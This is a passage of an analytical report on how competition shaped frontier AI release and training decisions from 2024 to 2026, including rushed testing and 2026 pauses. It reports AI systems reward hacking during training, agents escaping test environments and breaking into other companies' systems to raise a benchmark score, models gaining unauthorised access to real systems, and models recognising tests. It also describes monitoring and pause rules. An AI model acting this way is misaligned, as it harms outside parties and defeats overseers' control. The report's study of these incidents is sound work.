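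The suit makes rival-dependent policies look more attractive to companies, since each can publish its own conditions without negotiating with anyone. That may not protect them entirely, because the plaintiffs' case is based on public statements. A speed limit set by law would be legally safer, since companies would be obeying the government instead of coordinating with competitors. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and the White House has so far chosen self-regulation.

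## Release decisions after a rival moved ahead

Written policies describe what a company might do if a competitor gets ahead. Staff, journalists or the companies themselves have described what happened with a handful of releases since 2024. Some of these releases were hurried, but in 2026 developers also held back models and stopped training, sometimes while they were behind.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

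OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI already held first place on the ECI, so it was pre-empting a rival's announcement rather than regaining a lost lead. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team said the tests were sufficient but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

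The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before launch and worked up to 20 hours a day. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model's written persuasion as just inside "medium" risk, a level its policy allowed it to release. Longer testing might have found this before launch but would not have stopped the release.

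Outside experts had access to versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks, far longer than most testers get now. This is compatible with the account of rushed internal tests, because the experts started on unfinished versions, while the internal team had to assess catastrophic risk at the end.

At the next lead change, Anthropic took first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Five days later, OpenAI postponed the voice mode it had demonstrated in May, saying it needed another month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. The delay probably drew some attention away from OpenAI, but it did not affect the company's chance of regaining first place on the ECI, because voice does not count towards the index.

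### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google took the lead from OpenAI, which had held it for about six months, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. Google didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. OpenAI retook the lead on 16 April, 22 days after the release, so customers had almost no safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro while it led.

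Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. If so, the company delayed only the documentation. Outsiders could not check this at the time, and critics found the first version of the card too sparse to settle the question. Google's reason for waiting also depended on labeling the model "experimental", although ordinary users could try it within days.

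OpenAI also published less that month. On 14 April, while it was behind, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. That was true of the model's capabilities, and the omission fits a general loosening of disclosure better than a response to Google. Some outsiders tested o3 for less than a week, which is stronger evidence that OpenAI was rushing that spring.

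Google did better the second time it overtook OpenAI. It published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and said that UK AISI had tested the model early. Google was trying to catch up both times, so competitive position alone cannot explain the difference. Criticism of the first release may have contributed to the change.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that he was postponing work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He also told staff that a model due out the following week did better than Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google's launch.

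This is the clearest case in which a company's own internal message publicly linked it to a lead change, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The projects that Altman postponed were commercial, and OpenAI published a system card on launch day. The Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it, which is not necessarily a complaint about safety.

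The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and brought it forward because of Google. If so, competition moved the release up by less than three weeks. But Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, told reporters on launch day that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, and that OpenAI had been working on the model for many months. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can spend months building a model and still choose the launch date in a hurry.

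### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the government

By the following spring, the US government had become involved in release decisions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces this to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Five days later it released Claude Fable 5 and took first place from OpenAI.

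Anthropic had chosen broad filters so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, but the export control directive then forced it to suspend access after three days. The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's answer, GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group, on 26 June, and general release followed 13 days later. OpenAI therefore had a finished model within 17 days of losing the lead but could not sell it widely until a month after losing it.

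If the government makes a company wait 13 days to release a model, the company loses no sales by testing during those days. It also gains less from rushing its earlier tests if it expects a long review afterwards. But this depends on the review taking a fixed time. If the government reviews models in the order they arrive, developers have a new reason to submit first.

### What developers held back in 2026

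The table lists the main decisions in 2026 to withhold a model or slow its release, with each developer's public position in the September version of the ECI and later updates.

| Decision | Public position | Main prompt | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected users, April | Behind | The model's hacking abilities | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Behind | Flawed tasks that rewarded cheating | About a month |
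| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | Behind | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run, summer | Behind | The breach, and a need for more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, August | Behind | The breach and a possible "Critical" cyber rating | A few weeks |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training tasks, August | Ahead | Its own models' unauthorised actions | Several weeks, longer for some |
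| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Ahead | Another escape from a test environment | – |
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model, November | Ahead or roughly tied | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks |

Companies that were behind in public rankings made five of these eight decisions. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the pessimistic hypothesis, in which a developer that loses the lead always speeds up. However, Anthropic probably had the strongest model in April, when it limited Mythos Preview, so it may have felt much less pressure than its public ranking implied.

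Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

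By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use as faulty, and returned them to use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while most work on new features stopped. Anthropic published these figures months later, and nobody outside the company has confirmed how much progress it gave up. By its account, though, it set aside a large amount of work before any of its models had caused a public incident.

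### OpenAI slows down while behind

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

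The second prompt was a written threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, a finding that affected training as well as release. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Although Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI kept to the stricter rule, at least in this case, rather than looking for a careless rival whose conduct might let it use the framework's exception.

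OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks and restarted the large training run on 28 August. Fortune (2026) also reported a delay of some weeks, which it attributed to the pause after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has not published the original release date, so outsiders cannot tell when Astra would otherwise have been released or how much of the delay the cyber rating caused.

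OpenAI used some of the delay to improve its safeguards. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they do not isolate the effect of the delay, because Astra's training had changed in several ways. Apollo also found that Astra often recognised tests, so the absence of attempted attacks may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

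OpenAI estimates that monitoring also takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. If a monitor raises a serious alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring is an unusually concrete case of safety investment rising at a company that was behind. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it.

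However, Astra's outside testing was still very short, and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, one day after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. OpenAI had already announced on 1 September that Astra was coming soon, so the launch was not simply a response to Anthropic. But after weeks of work to strengthen its safeguards, OpenAI did not take a few more for outside tests. Even for a single model, a longer total delay can come with a shorter testing window.

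In late September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had paused again after its agents again escaped a secure environment, despite the upgrades made after July. OpenAI was in first place this time, so its two pauses fell on either side of a lead change, but both followed an escape. Incidents therefore explain the pauses better than OpenAI's position in the race does, though a company with a secure lead might have waited longer before restarting in August.

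In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only the more advanced firm creates danger, and a follower can safely race. The model leaves out cases like OpenAI's in the summer, when its agents attacked other companies while it was publicly behind. A follower can have good reasons to slow down if its accidents hurt its customers, reputation and research.

### Anthropic's pause while ahead

OpenAI's disclosure of a failure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar faults, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. UK AISI reported a further incident, involving Mythos 5, on 4 August. Anthropic's response to a rival's accident differs from the behaviour in Domingos and Han's experiment, where people tended to copy a rival's unsafe move.

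Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also "paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". RL environments are reinforcement learning settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause in the training of unreleased models, which could suggest that all such training stopped, but Anthropic's wording covers only higher-risk RL environments.

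Anthropic's public position in August was less cautious than its later account. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had probably been under way when the article appeared. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic considered its pause much smaller than OpenAI's, but the episode shows that a company's public remarks about a rival can mislead readers about its own training.

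Longer testing might not have prevented the incidents, because the existing tests may have been unable to trigger the fault however long they ran. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### The quiet at the frontier in August

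For much of the summer, no new model took first place. In the September version of the ECI, 85 days passed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, compared with a median gap of about seven weeks. In the July version, where Fable 5 never led, the gap was 132 days, the longest since GPT-4. Siegler compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement.

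Development continued inside the companies. On 14 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. OpenAI was meanwhile writing about rapid progress in its internal research. When the ranking changes little, developers may be training more slowly, or they may only be releasing less of what they have. Releasing less reduces the danger to the public but does little about accidents during development, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

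Siegler lists other explanations besides fear of the new models. The companies may have wanted to control their spending before selling shares, or may have run out of computing power. The documented pauses make caution at least part of the explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for a shortage of computing power comes from September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. Astra came out only that month, so this is weak evidence of a shortage in August.

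A chip shortage would make a pause cheaper, because the chips freed from training could serve paying customers. But OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which suggests that it did more than shift chips from training to customers.

The July open letter on pacing may also have contributed to the pauses, and Nolan reports that some in the industry credited it for them. It may have made later pauses easier to announce, but OpenAI took its first steps immediately after the breach, which it disclosed a week before the letter appeared. The signatories had argued that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Within weeks, two of their employers slowed down on their own, though only partly and briefly.

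### A delay with no accident behind it

Anthropic's latest delay is a useful test of whether competition rules out restraint, because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's explanation. He writes that the delay runs "from November to January" and gives Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He adds that "we undertook it proactively".

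Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no specific commitments for a race as close as that November's, so the company did more than the policy required, and anyone who used the policy to predict the company's behaviour would have been wrong.

At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 1.6 ECI points in six weeks. That is more than the margin in four of the eleven company-level lead changes, which supports Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial. The six-week delay to pre-training could set Anthropic back by less than this, because the company might make up time afterwards and can keep improving its current models in the meantime.

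A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a sham. A third said OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn, which would leave the two companies in the same relative position. These are guesses by outsiders, but Anthropic could answer the first commenter's question by showing an independent evaluator its original training schedule. Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun work at the company.

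### Whose accounts survive

Staff told journalists about the hurried cases (the testing of GPT-4o and the code red), while the companies themselves announced most of the 2026 pauses. Employees rarely tell journalists that testing went well, and companies rarely announce that they skipped a test, so press reports can show that rushing happens but not how common it is. Suppose a company makes 40 releases, and journalists hear about half of the rushed ones and none of the others. They would find five cases if the company rushed ten releases and ten if it rushed twenty, but either way every case they found would be a rushed one.

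Commercial interests can also bias announcements of restraint. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. Both were also preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and expecting a stock market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. A leader has an interest in everyone slowing down, but that explains calls for a common limit better than a unilateral delay, which can make a company lose its lead.

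Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but argues that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. The record of 2026 contains all three. The April freeze and the November delay look voluntary, and the August pause followed embarrassing incidents. The government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, so that decision isn't evidence of the company's restraint.

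Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. Gizmodo was also wary of relying on voluntary pauses while competition continued. The second escape at OpenAI supports Adler's point about controls, but it does not establish that competition caused the failure, since a hard engineering problem could have produced the same result at a company with no rivals.

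Records of what each company did cannot show what it would have released, or when, without the rival. The evidence is best for GPT-5.2, because one report gives both the approximate date first planned and the date that replaced it. For Astra, too much is unknown to say what would have happened. Without the breach, OpenAI might have launched it in mid-August and taken first place two or three weeks sooner. Anthropic might then have responded with Fable 5.1 or with the stronger model it already had, or it might have held both back because its own incidents that summer had given it reasons to wait.
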